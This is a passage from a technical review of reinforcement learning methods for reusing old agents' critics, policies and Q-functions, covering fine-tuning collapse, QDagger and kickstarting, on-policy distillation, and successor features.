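Two papers from the autumn of 2026 look to the actor for the cause of the collapse. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents without offline data on Kitchen, Antmaze and Adroit tasks. They varied the warm-up length, number of updates per step, batch size, learning rates and network sizes, but none of these changes reliably prevented an early collapse. Penalizing the critic for moving away from its pre-trained preferences slowed its change as intended, but performance still collapsed. Sudden jumps in the Q-values didn't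 reliably predict a collapse.

ANCHOR therefore restrains the actor. It keeps the new policy close to the pre-trained one with a penalty like that of kickstarting, which helped in NetHack, and reduces the penalty's weight β to zero during training. If the actor could represent any policy, the best one for a given β would be

π(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β)

Suppose the old policy picks a good action 90 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent, and a faulty critic values the bad action 1 higher than the good one. With a β of 2, the new policy still picks the good action 85 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 55 percent of the time, and at 0.1 almost never. The penalty limits the critic's influence while its values are least reliable. If the critic is still wrong when β gets close to zero, the actor will shift toward the actions the critic overrates.

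ANCHOR greatly reduced early collapses and had the best average final success rate over six tasks. Keeping the penalty at full strength also prevented collapses but could limit later improvement. ANCHOR made much less difference when the pre-trained policy was poor, since there was little performance to protect. It also failed to improve on the pre-trained policy in a very large maze.

These results conflict less with WSRL's than they seem to. Cho and colleagues measure how far performance drops in the first 100,000 steps, while Zhou and colleagues accept an early drop and emphasize how quickly the agent recovers. For a robot that could injure someone, the size of the drop may matter more than the speed of recovery.

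*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem in the actor. The flow policies in FQL and similar algorithms learn by imitating the dataset, and the usual code continues this imitation during fine-tuning. Once the offline data are gone, the policy can only imitate the agent's own recent actions. It loses the variety in the original data, so the agent tries fewer actions and has even less variety to imitate.

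The remedy is to freeze the flow policy when fine-tuning starts and keep training the critic, which chooses among the actions the frozen policy proposes. In FQL, the second actor also keeps learning. The table shows final success rates on two task families when imitation stopped at different points in a million steps of fine-tuning.

| Imitation stopped after | Two cubes | Ant soccer |
|---|---|---|
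| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The imitation loss doesn't train the critic, so it can harm the critic only through the data. The critic gradually lost the ability to tell the best fifth of attempts from the worst fifth when imitation continued, but kept it when the flow policy was frozen. A warm-up of 25,000 steps prevented complete failure, but freezing still gave much better results. Freezing has to be combined with a policy that can represent several good actions. When Islam and colleagues replaced the flow policy with a single Gaussian, the agent failed even without further imitation.

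This suggests that some failures that seem to come from an inherited critic begin when the actor stops supplying useful data. But every agent in the main comparison inherited its critic, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new critic would have done as well.

### What could explain the disagreement

Three of the papers compare inherited critics with new ones, and they do so under different conditions.

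| | Offline data during fine-tuning | Updates per step | Effect of inheriting the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Dropped | 4 | Faster learning in Antmaze, no extra benefit in some other tasks |
| Dong and colleagues | Half of each batch | 1, or 20 in further tests | Little or none, sometimes harmful |
| Li and colleagues | Kept in the replay buffer | 1 | Often harmful on OGBench, about neutral on Robomimic |

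The most important difference may be whether the offline data remain available during fine-tuning. If they do, a new critic can soon learn from them most of what pre-training would have taught it, so the old critic adds little. If they don't, the old critic is the only record of which actions led to reward. This would explain why the clearest benefit appeared in WSRL, which fine-tunes without the offline data. It can't be the only factor, because WSRL's pre-trained critic made no difference in some tasks.

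The content of the data also matters. Dong and colleagues found that a few successful demonstrations show the critic almost no alternatives. The Antmaze data, by contrast, include many routes through the maze, both good and bad. Size alone is not enough, since new critics often did better than old ones on the OGBench datasets, which contain between 1 million and 100 million transitions. Li and colleagues describe these datasets as having few successes and poor coverage, so the old critic had mostly learned how a weak policy fails.

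With more updates per step, the agent needs less new experience to correct an inherited critic, but a new critic also catches up sooner. More updates could therefore reduce both the harm and the benefit of reusing old values. The number of updates probably doesn't explain Dong and colleagues' result, since pre-training the critic brought no meaningful gain at 20 updates per step either.

A badly shaped critic can also do more harm in SAC, where it can lead the actor far from good actions, than in QC and EXPO, where it can only choose among actions that an imitation policy proposes. EXPO also allows small adjustments to those actions. The training differed too, since WSRL's critic and actor came from the same offline training, whereas Dong and colleagues added a critic to an actor trained only by imitation.

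A developer can check some of this before deciding. One check is to compare the critic's predictions with the returns the pre-trained actor earns during the 5,000 steps of a WSRL-style warm-up. Another, which needs no new data, is to measure how much the Q-values vary between plausible actions in the same state. This shows whether the critic can guide the actor's choices.

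## Reincarnating reinforcement learning: building new agents from old ones

A developer who changes an agent's network or learning algorithm often can't load the old critic because its weights no longer fit. But the old agent can still act, and its stored data remain usable. Agarwal and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely use old agents and their data to build new ones instead of training each version from scratch, an approach they call reincarnating reinforcement learning.

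### Surgery on OpenAI Five

Large projects had already reused old agents with ad hoc methods. OpenAI Five kept its trained weights through more than twenty changes to its network or its game, using a procedure its developers called surgery. Berner and colleagues write that the new network should choose each action with the same probability as the old one in any game situation. To widen a layer, they gave the new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the new units had no effect on the next layer until training changed their outgoing weights. The policy and the value estimates came from the same central network, so surgery preserved the value estimates too.

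After each surgery, the developers held the learning rate at zero for several hours while the optimizer's running averages adjusted. They introduced new actions in a gradually increasing share of games. On one occasion when they introduced a new action all at once, the agent used it badly and then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone used it badly.

Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after every major surgery would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. But the inherited agent stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached, even though Rerun started from scratch and used about a fifth of the computation. Rerun also had the final code and better settings from the start, so inheritance may explain only part of the gap.

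Some leftover parameters hurt the agent's performance, and training never corrected the problem. Surgery couldn't easily remove parts of the network, so 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment stayed in place. When a team member set them to zero, the agent won about 55 percent of its games against the unmodified version.

The order of changes also mattered. Rerun's skill fell when it began to use Divine Rapier, an item that drops to the ground when its owner dies. OpenAI Five encountered the item only after its developers had made the five heroes share their rewards fully, and its skill did not fall. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too variable for Rerun to learn a reliable value function.

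AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, used population-based training, which trains many agents at once and periodically replaces weaker ones with altered copies of the best. *Beyond Tabula Rasa* (Agarwal and Schwarzer, 2022) also lists a robot hand that solved Rubik's cubes, whose developers trained new policies to imitate old ones. Copying weights, as population-based training does, requires similar networks. Imitation works between any two networks, but it produces only a policy, not a value function.

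### Fine-tuning the old network

If the architecture stays the same, a developer can load the old weights and stored data and continue training. Agarwal and colleagues did this with two DQN agents whose scores on ten Atari games had nearly stopped rising. Further training at the original learning rate brought no improvement, but one million extra frames at a lower rate raised the score of the original DQN by 50 percent and that of a version trained with a newer optimizer, Adam, by 25 percent. The original had already trained on 200 million frames, so the extra experience can hardly explain the gain. Smaller updates probably reduced the constant accidental changes in the agent's choices.

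They then fine-tuned the original DQN with Adam and targets that included three real rewards. After 20 million frames, the fine-tuned agent matched one trained from scratch with Adam for 400 million. Fine-tuning took a few hours instead of a week, but only because the old agent already existed.

### What a policy leaves out

A new architecture needs the other route, which Agarwal and colleagues call policy-to-value reincarnation. The new agent, the student, learns Q-values. It receives only the policy and some of the data from the old agent, the teacher.

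A policy contains less information than a value function. Suppose the teacher picks actions with Boltzmann probabilities at temperature τ. Then

τ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − c(s)

where c(s) is the same for every action in the state. The probabilities reveal how far apart the Q-values are but not how high they are. Values of 1 and 2 produce the same choices as values of 101 and 102. A Q-learning student needs the level too, because its targets include the value of the next state.

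Copying the policy into an actor doesn't solve this. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained an actor to medium skill and paired it with a new, random critic. The actor's performance decayed because the critic gave it poor guidance.

In their own method, JSRL, the teacher controls the start of each episode to bring the student to a good starting position. As the student improves, the student takes over earlier, until it plays the whole episode. Uchendu and colleagues prove that if the teacher visits the states that matter, the experience needed grows only polynomially with the length of the task. A student that starts with all values at zero and explores at random can need exponentially more.

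### QDagger and weaning

Agarwal and colleagues' method, QDagger, combines Q-learning with Dagger, an imitation method in which an expert shows what it would do in the states the learner visits. The student minimizes

temporal-difference error² − λ Σ π_T(a|s) log π_S(a|s)

The first term is the usual gap between a Q-value and its target. The second, the distillation term, is smallest when the student's probabilities π_S match the teacher's probabilities π_T. The student's probabilities come from its own Q-values through the Boltzmann formula, so copying the teacher changes those Q-values directly. Training has two phases:

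1. The student trains on the teacher's last million stored transitions, using both terms.
2. The student acts for itself and trains on its own data, again with both terms, while λ falls to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues call the decrease in λ "weaning." In their main Atari experiments, λ was 1 minus the ratio of the student's return to the teacher's, with a minimum of zero. A student that earned 80 percent of the teacher's return therefore had a λ of 0.2. After 6 million frames, λ was zero regardless of the student's return.

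Kickstarting, the method that doubled the NetHack agent's score, shows why weaning matters. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) trained a large student with a smaller teacher on 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world. They added a similar distillation term to an actor-critic agent's loss and tried several schedules for the term's weight. On their scale, a score of 100 would mean human-level performance on every task.

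| Training | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|
| Small teacher | 39.7 |
| Large agent from scratch | 51.9 |
| Large student, constant weight of 1 | 41.2 |
| Large student, weight falling to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| Large student, weight falling to 0 over 4 billion frames | 53.1 |

With a constant weight, the student ended up only slightly better than its teacher and well below an agent that had no teacher.

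### The Atari test

For the main test, Agarwal and colleagues trained a DQN teacher for 400 million frames on each of ten Atari games. DQN students then trained for 10 million frames, with weaning complete after 6 million. The researchers tested QDagger, kickstarting, JSRL and three methods that rely on the teacher's data. Offline pre-training used CQL. Rehearsal mixed a small share of the teacher's transitions into the student's training. DQfD replaced the distillation term with a penalty that applied unless the teacher's action had a Q-value higher than all others by a fixed margin.

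The table gives average scores over three runs per game, with the best settings found for each method.

| Agent | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Q*bert | Games above the teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 14,228 | 7,614 | 11,437 | – |
| QDagger | 17,056 | 6,892 | 16,199 | 7 of 10 |
| Kickstarting | 7,850 | 2,460 | 10,028 | 2 of 10 |
| Offline pre-training | 12,099 | 959 | 16,422 | 2 of 10 |
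| DQfD | 5,326 | 533 | 13,387 | 1 of 10 |
| JSRL | 1,141 | 570 | 5,829 | 1 of 10 |
| Rehearsal | 2,859 | 657 | 10,649 | 0 of 10 |

A student trained from scratch scored about 0.39, where 0 is random play and 1 is the teacher's performance. QDagger was the only method to outperform the teacher overall. JSRL did no better than training from scratch, probably because the student rarely reached the teacher's states on its own and so didn't learn to correct its own mistakes.

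Kickstarting and DQfD lost performance when weaning ended. DQfD's drop was severe even when its targets included several real rewards, while kickstarting's was severe only when they included one. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the imitation term had pushed the Q-values away from those that bootstrapping alone would produce, so the values had to readjust once the term disappeared. With three real rewards per target, students recovered quickly, but using more than three slowed learning.

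QDagger differs from kickstarting only in pre-training on the teacher's data, so that phase accounts for its advantage here. On three of four games, a million transitions newly collected with the teacher's policy worked about as well as the teacher's replay buffer, so the data don't have to come from storage.

CleanRL, an open-source library of reinforcement learning programs, includes an independent version of QDagger that scored 335 on Breakout and 8,025 on Beam Rider, compared with 275 and 6,514 in the original test. Its students used a larger network and trained on four times as many frames, so the scores confirm that the method works but not that the new version is better.

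QDagger also worked when the student was a different kind of agent. Agarwal and colleagues transferred the fine-tuned DQN's policy to an agent that used Rainbow, a more advanced algorithm, and a much deeper network. The student outperformed its teacher within 5 million frames. After 50 million, it nearly matched the score the same agent reached after 100 million frames of training from scratch.

### Humanoids and balloons

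The benefit was temporary for a simulated humanoid learning to run. The teacher had trained for 10 million steps with TD3, and fine-tuning eventually made it worse. A student with larger networks and a different algorithm, D4PG, learned faster with QDagger than from scratch for the first 10 million steps. After that, the two approaches performed about equally well, though starting from scratch took an extra 10 to 12 hours of computation.

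In the third test, a simulated balloon had to stay within 50 kilometers of a ground station. It could only rise, sink or hold its altitude, so it had to find winds blowing in useful directions. The teacher, Perciatelli, had trained at large scale for more than a month, while new agents had 10 to 12 hours to train.

None of the agents trained from scratch matched Perciatelli. With QDagger, one student matched it and another, with a memory for past observations, did better. But a fine-tuned Perciatelli beat every reincarnated student. Perciatelli had trained on a wider region than the test covered, and its weights retained what it had learned there. The students received only its action probabilities and 2 million transitions from its latest training. Using the distillation term only during pre-training gave much worse results, which suggests that 2 million transitions were too few to replace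 continued access to the teacher's action probabilities.

### How the teacher's horizon reaches the student

The distillation term contains no discount factor and trains the student to choose actions as the teacher would, whatever horizon the teacher used. If both use the same temperature, as in the Atari test, the term is smallest when the differences between the student's Q-values for different actions match the teacher's. Those differences depend on the teacher's discount factor, so the student can learn part of the old value function without receiving any Q-values.

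In the first fork from Samiei and colleagues, a teacher with a gamma of 0.9 values left at 10 and right at 131.22. A student with a gamma of 0.2 should value them at 10 and 0.32. Suppose the student stores its values in a table and tries both branches equally often, with a λ of 3 and a temperature of 0.1. The two terms then balance when the student values left at 5.08 and right at 5.24, so it turns right. Both values are wrong, and the error spreads to the step before the fork, which now has a target of 0.2 × 5.24 = 1.05 instead of 2.

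As λ falls, the student switches to left once

λ < temperature × gap

where the gap is how much better left is under the student's own objective. Here it is 9.68, so the switch comes at a λ of 0.97, well before weaning ends. If left were better by only 0.5, the teacher's choice would prevail until λ fell below 0.05. The teacher's horizon therefore lasts longest in decisions that matter little to the student.

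It can also persist after weaning. In the earlier example with costs, A gives −1 now and B gives −1 on every later step. The far-sighted teacher chooses A, while a student with a gamma of 0 should choose B. If B appears in neither the teacher's data nor the student's, the temporal-difference term keeps A's value at −1, and the distillation term pushes B's value down toward −9. After weaning, a greedy student keeps choosing A, so it never corrects B's value. This is the same pessimistic error that a warm start causes, here produced by the teacher's choices alone.

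No published test of QDagger appears to have given the student a shorter horizon than its teacher. Agarwal and colleagues varied the teacher, the network and the algorithm, but not the discount factor.

Schmitt and colleagues found that a student can learn abilities from copying a teacher's actions even when those actions don't directly show them. In one navigation task, the agent had to find the same goal repeatedly from random starting points in a maze. An agent trained from scratch on all 30 tasks at once never learned to remember the layout, but a teacher trained only on this task did, and so did the student it kickstarted. The distillation term didn't explicitly target memory, but the student couldn't predict the teacher's actions without remembering the maze. A student could similarly learn far-sighted behavior if it must track distant consequences to predict what the teacher will do.

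Agarwal and colleagues reincarnated the same student from two teachers with similar scores, one trained from scratch and one fine-tuned, and the resulting students performed differently. They conclude that the teacher's behavior matters as well as its performance. They also warn that reincarnation could carry forward biases or other undesirable traits from earlier systems. Weaning removes the pressure to copy such a trait, but the student would lose the trait only if the reward favored something else and the student explored enough.

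### Later ways to pass on values

Some later methods use the teacher's values directly. In *RLAF* (2025), the student's target is

β × teacher's average Q-value + (1 − β) × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

where β shrinks by a constant factor with each visit. If that factor is 0.9, the teacher's weight falls below 1 percent after 44 visits. The old discount factor enters each target through the teacher's Q-value, and it fades only in parts of the task that the student visits. *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation* (2023) instead uses the old value function as a policy-gradient baseline, and needs none of the old data.

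An old critic may need to adapt before it is useful. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a method that uses the teacher's critic to decide when the teacher should advise the student. The critic was uninformative at the start of the student's training, and it was hard to predict how long it would take to adapt.

*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) extracts Q-values from a robot policy trained by imitation and uses them to start reinforcement learning. The method performed well with or without the old data in the replay buffer, while a rival method, IBRL, depended heavily on that data.

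### Students that train one token at a time

The clearest case of a student with a shorter training horizon than its teacher comes from language models. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token. The reward for a token is

log π_T(token) − log π_S(token)

which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses a discount factor of zero, so each token's update ignores its effect on later tokens. Higher discount factors are more correct mathematically but didn't improve results in practice.

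The student still learned to solve problems that take many steps. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 60 to 70 percent after about 150 training steps. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training on more teacher-written examples would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation. The teacher had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, and its token probabilities reflected what it had learned about where a line of reasoning leads.

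If those probabilities followed the Boltzmann formula, each token's reward would contain the teacher's long-horizon Q-value divided by the temperature, minus a constant for that state. The teacher would then act like a frozen value function in the reward. On-policy distillation normally involves no weaning, so these results don't show whether the student's multi-step reasoning would persist if it were trained on a one-step reward from another source.

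Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPD+*, derive the same zero-discount update and call the method a crucial part of training modern language models. They point out that the reward depends on the student's own probabilities, although the usual code treats it as fixed. For the reward above, ignoring this dependence is harmless on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline is. But with two other measures of disagreement with the teacher, it made accuracy on a tool-use task fall to zero, and a one-line correction raised accuracy to about 60 percent.

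Including later scores from the teacher when judging each step can make distillation worse if those scores are unreliable. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) shows this with a teacher and a student that navigate toward different targets on a plane. When the directions differed by 45 degrees or less, the student could learn from either immediate scores or scores summed over the rest of the path. At 60 degrees or more, the student moved into areas where the teacher's guidance was poor, and the summed scores carried those errors back to its early moves.

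*GR-OPD* (2026) found a similar problem in language models. With a gamma of 1, the student's accuracy improved at first, then declined as its answers grew longer, while accuracy kept improving with a gamma of 0.99.

Even a reliable score for the next token can mislead a student that can't carry out the rest of the teacher's plan. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that moving partway toward a better teacher doesn't always improve the student, because an action that is good given how the teacher will continue may be bad for a student that will continue differently. The paper's method therefore accounts for how good each action is under the student's current policy, and it can produce a student that surpasses its teacher.

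## Reusing Q-functions when the reward changes

A developer may want to reuse an agent in the same world for a new purpose, such as collecting different objects in the same building. The old Q-values estimate the sum of the old rewards, so they are wrong for the new task even if the discount factor, gamma, stays the same. They may still rank many actions correctly, so developers have tried copying them, correcting them and combining several sets.

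### Copying values into a new task

The simplest method initializes the new Q-function with the parameters of the old one. Taylor and Stone (2005), in *Behavior Transfer for Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in keepaway, a simulated soccer exercise in which keepers try to keep the ball from takers for as long as possible. The agents first learned with three keepers against two takers, then with four against three. The reward in both versions was the time the ball stayed in play, but the second had 19 state measurements instead of 13 and one more teammate to pass to.

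Copying the weights unchanged failed because the old function had no values for the new pass or the new measurements. Taylor and Stone filled the gaps by analogy. For example, passing to the third teammate started with the values for passing to the second. The new agents gave both passes the same values at first, and many of their starting values were wrong, but the agents needed much less training than those that started from zero.

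Wrong values can help because they affect which experience the agent collects. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, note that copied values bias exploration and action choice in the new task. For example, a keeper that already passes sensibly gets to practise long possessions. The same bias is harmful if the new reward favors something the old one penalized, since a greedy agent may never try an action whose inherited value is too low. Developers can also use old values as a shaping potential. Narvekar (2018) does this with the sum of several earlier Q-functions in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning*.

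Whether copying helped depends on the measure. Narvekar and colleagues list as measures the agent's performance at the start, the time it takes to reach a chosen score, and its final performance. An agent can start well without improving its final performance, as happened with some of the pre-trained critics that Dong and colleagues tested. The result also depends on whether one counts the time spent training the old agent.

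### How wrong the old values can be

Let d be the largest difference between the old and new reward for any action in any state. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the optimal Q-values for the two rewards differ by at most

d / (1 − gamma)

The proof works like the one for a change of gamma. Let D be the largest difference between the two sets of optimal values. The immediate rewards account for at most d of it and the next values for at most gamma × D, so D is at most d + gamma × D. Solving for D gives the formula.

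An agent that keeps following the old optimal policy can lose up to twice this amount. If no reward changes by more than 0.1, the limits are:

| Gamma | Largest change in optimal values | Largest loss from keeping the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 20 |

A shorter horizon therefore limits the error that a changed reward can cause in old values. The error reaches that limit only if the agent's reward differs by the full amount, in the same direction, on every step. If only one reward changes, by 0.1 and 20 steps ahead, the present value changes by 0.08 at a gamma of 0.99 and by 0.01 at 0.9.

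Values can change a lot without changing the agent's behavior. In a task that never ends, adding 0.1 to every reward raises every value by 10 at a gamma of 0.99, but the agent's choices stay the same. If the task can end, the agent collects more of the added reward by keeping the episode going, so its behavior may change.

If a developer changes both the reward and gamma, the total error is at most the sum of the two bounds. In the earlier example, where gamma drops from 0.99 to 0.9, a reward change of 0.1 adds at most 1 to the bound of 90. If the Q-function is stored in a table, full sweeps shrink both errors at the same rate.

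### How often copying helps a neural network

Researchers who design their own pairs of tasks can unintentionally pick pairs that suit their method. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using the variants that Atari's designers built into their games. Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway together have 72 versions, with changes such as invisible aliens, a smaller paddle or thicker traffic. Rusu and colleagues trained an improved version of DQN on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps, then fine-tuned its value function on each variant for 10 million.

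In most cases, the fine-tuned agent beat both the unchanged old agent and a new one trained from scratch for 10 million steps. The benefit varied greatly. On some Freeway variants, for example, an agent could learn a lot from scratch in the same time. Another old agent was often a better starting point than the one trained on the basic game. Without further training, an agent picked at random from the three most suitable old agents reached a median of more than 40 percent of the score of an agent trained fully on the variant, and did better than the agent from the basic game. But finding those three requires testing the candidates on the new variant.

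Most of these variants change how the game looks or moves, and only some of the Breakout ones change how the player scores. The study is therefore better evidence about reusing Q-networks in general than about new rewards. It also doesn't separate the effect of reusing the old values from the effect of reusing the visual features in the same network. *On Neural Consolidation for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that transferring the visual features alone was not enough, and that transferring the full network was as likely to hurt as to help.

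Negative transfer occurs when an agent learns a task worse after earlier training than it would from scratch. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) reports severe cases among simulated robot-arm tasks. Agents trained from scratch learned to push an object past a wall with a high success rate, but agents that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed completely at the wall task, even after 3 million steps. This happened with both SAC and PPO.

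Ahn and colleagues then trained agents on three longer sequences of tasks, one chosen for low negative transfer, one chosen for high negative transfer, and one with tasks drawn at random. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between an agent's success rate on a task right after training on it and the success rate of an agent trained on that task from scratch.

| Sequence | SAC, fine-tuned | PPO, fine-tuned | SAC, reset before each task | PPO, reset before each task |
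|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low negative transfer | −9.6 | −37.9 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| Random | −19.3 | −42.5 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| High negative transfer | −50.0 | −62.4 | −4.1 | +2.5 |

In the agents with resets, the actor and critic started each task with new random weights. To keep the old skills, each finished policy was copied into a separate network that never learned by trial and error.

Forgetting can't explain the losses, because an agent that retained its old skills well through behavioral cloning still lost 51.3 points with SAC on the sequence with high negative transfer. A general loss of plasticity doesn't fully explain them either, because several remedies for it failed on the wall task, and the same networks did much better on the next task. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on the preceding task.

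The actor and critic were reset together, so the experiments don't show which one caused the harm. PPO was harmed more than SAC even though its actor depends less directly on its critic, which suggests that old Q-values were not the main cause. In another test, a newly reset network that received features from the earlier tasks also did poorly, so some of the harm may come from old features.

### Starting from the highest earlier values

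An agent that has solved several tasks can choose starting values that are unlikely to be too low. Abel, Jinnai and colleagues (2018), in *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, propose MaxQInit, which starts each entry of the new Q-table at its highest value from any earlier task. An action worth 2, 3 and 5 in three earlier tasks would start at 5. If a starting value is too high, the agent may waste effort on that action, but it lowers the value as it gains experience.

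Without earlier tasks, a cautious agent would have to start every value at the highest possible return, Rmax / (1 − gamma), which is 10 for rewards of at most 1 and a gamma of 0.9. If earlier tasks let it start an action at 5 instead, and another action in the same state turns out to be worth 7, the agent never needs to try the first action.

MaxQInit preserves the PAC-MDP guarantee that, with high probability, the agent takes only a limited number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than the best one. The limit grows polynomially with the size of the task and with 1/ε and 1/(1 − gamma). For R-Max, a table-based algorithm that assigns optimistic values to actions it has rarely tried, the limit is also proportional to the number of state-action pairs whose starting value is no more than ε below the best value in that state. Lower starting values reduce this number, and the guarantee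 holds as long as none of them is below the correct value.

For MaxQInit to meet that requirement, the tasks must share the same states and actions and come from a fixed distribution, and the agent must have learned accurate Q-functions for the earlier ones. It must also have seen enough tasks, at least

ln(chance of failure) / ln(1 − probability of the rarest task)

If the rarest task has a probability of 0.1 and the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, the agent needs to train on 29 tasks before it reuses their Q-functions. Until then, it starts every value at the maximum possible value.

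After 29 draws, any particular task has at least a 95 percent chance of having appeared. Abel and colleagues state that the starting values are then high enough for all tasks at once, but this seems to require more draws. With ten equally likely tasks, there is only about a 60 percent chance that all ten have appeared after 29 draws, and it takes 51 draws to reach 95 percent.

MaxQInit helps less when the tasks are very different. If the goal can be anywhere, almost every action was valuable in some earlier task, so almost every value starts high. The method would still work with a shorter horizon, though, because values learned at a higher gamma can't be too low at a lower one if rewards are never negative, as Abel and colleagues assume.

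If only one similar earlier task is available, the developer can add a safety margin to that task's values. If no reward has changed by more than d, adding d / (1 − gamma) to every old optimal value ensures that none is below the new optimal value. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops this idea for a broader measure of the distance between tasks. Its algorithm keeps the PAC-MDP guarantee and showed no negative transfer in experiments.

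### Successor features

A Q-value is a single total, so it doesn't show which rewards it contains. Barreto and colleagues store an itemized version instead. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

In a task with red and green items, φ₁ could be 1 when the agent picks up a red item and φ₂ could be 1 when it picks up a green one. The weights w₁ and w₂ are then the rewards for picking up a red item and a green item.

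The successor features of an action, ψ₁ and ψ₂, are the discounted numbers of red and green items the agent can expect to collect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. The Q-value of the action under that policy is then

Q = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂

The agent learns successor features ψ by bootstrapping, as it learns Q-values, but with the features φ in place of the reward. The target for ψ(s, a) is φ + γψ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action. When the reward changes, the agent only has to learn the new weights, which it can estimate from the rewards it observes. It then has the old policy's correct Q-values for the new reward.

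The old policy may perform poorly under the new reward. Barreto and colleagues therefore combine several old policies through generalized policy improvement. The agent computes each action's Q-value under every old policy, then takes the action with the highest Q-value under any of them.

Suppose one old policy learned to collect red items and another to collect green ones, both with a gamma of 0.9. The agent can go left, right or to the middle. The left has three red items in a row, and the right has three green ones. The middle has one red and one green item together, followed by a choice of one more item of either color. The table lists the successor features as (red, green).

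| Action | Red policy | Green policy | Highest Q if both colors are worth 1 | Highest Q if red is worth 1 and green −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (2.71, 0) | (2.71, 0) | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Middle | (1.9, 1) | (1, 1.9) | 2.90 | 0.90 |
| Right | (0, 2.71) | (0, 2.71) | 2.71 | −2.71 |

If both colors are worth 1, the agent goes to the middle, although the red policy would have sent it left and the green policy would have sent it right. If green items become harmful, the agent goes left. Neither change requires retraining the successor features.

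Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy under the new reward, apart from a possible loss of 2ε / (1 − gamma) if the Q-values are off by up to ε. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

2 / (1 − gamma) × (largest feature size × distance to the nearest old weights + ε)

The second bound is often too loose to be useful. In the example with both colors worth 1, it allows a loss of about 28, although no policy can earn more than 2.9.

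In one experiment, agents moved through four rooms containing three kinds of objects. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and gave the objects different rewards. An agent using successor features earned more than twice as much reward per task as one that sometimes followed whole old policies, which earned about twice as much as one using Q-learning from scratch. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm using successor features trained on four of 12 target positions and also improved on the eight it had never practised.

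Successor features carry over to a new reward but not to a new horizon, because the discount is built into them. The 2.71 for going left is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81. With a gamma of 0.5 it should be 1.75, and the red policy's 1.9 for the middle should be 1.5. New weights can't make both corrections, because they multiply every red item by the same amount regardless of when it arrives. The agent would have to relearn the successor features or store a set for each gamma. The exception is a gamma of 0, where the Q-value is just the immediate reward, which the agent can compute from the original features and the weights alone.

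The choice of old policies also matters. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, recommend training each policy to collect one kind of item and avoid all others. They prove that one such policy per feature is enough to earn the highest total reward for any weights. The proof assumes a deterministic world in which the agent can collect each kind of item separately, and it does not account for how long the agent takes. Some rewards, such as a bonus for collecting equal numbers of two items, are not a weighted sum of the chosen features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the method to such rewards.

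### When the best plan is new

Generalized policy improvement evaluates an action by assuming that the agent will follow an old policy from the next step on. It can therefore miss a plan that no old policy would carry out. Vora and Zhang (2025) illustrate this in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation* with a grid where some locations pay 1 dollar, others pay 1 euro, and mixed ones pay 0.6 of each. Each old policy was trained to collect only dollars or only euros. The new reward counts both, so a mixed location is worth 1.2.

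Suppose a dollar, a euro and a mixed location each lie two steps from the start, in different directions, and gamma is 0.9. Going to the mixed location is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and going to the dollar is worth 0.9. But after one step toward the mixed location, either old policy would turn back for its own currency, so generalized policy improvement values that step at only 0.73. The agent therefore goes to the dollar or the euro.

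In Vora and Zhang's experiments, starting from such values slowed learning. On a racetrack task, where the new behavior differed greatly from earlier behaviors, the agent with successor features needed extra training to find the best policy.

Vora and Zhang's own method, Q-Manipulation, uses old Q-functions to rule out actions. For each old reward, it needs the Q-values of the best and worst possible policies. If the new reward is a sum of the old ones, the sum of the old best values is an upper limit on each new value, because no policy can exceed the best value on any part. Adding the best value for one part to the worst values for the rest gives a lower limit. The method then tightens both limits step by step and removes any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit. Vora and Zhang prove that this never removes an optimal action if the initial limits are correct.

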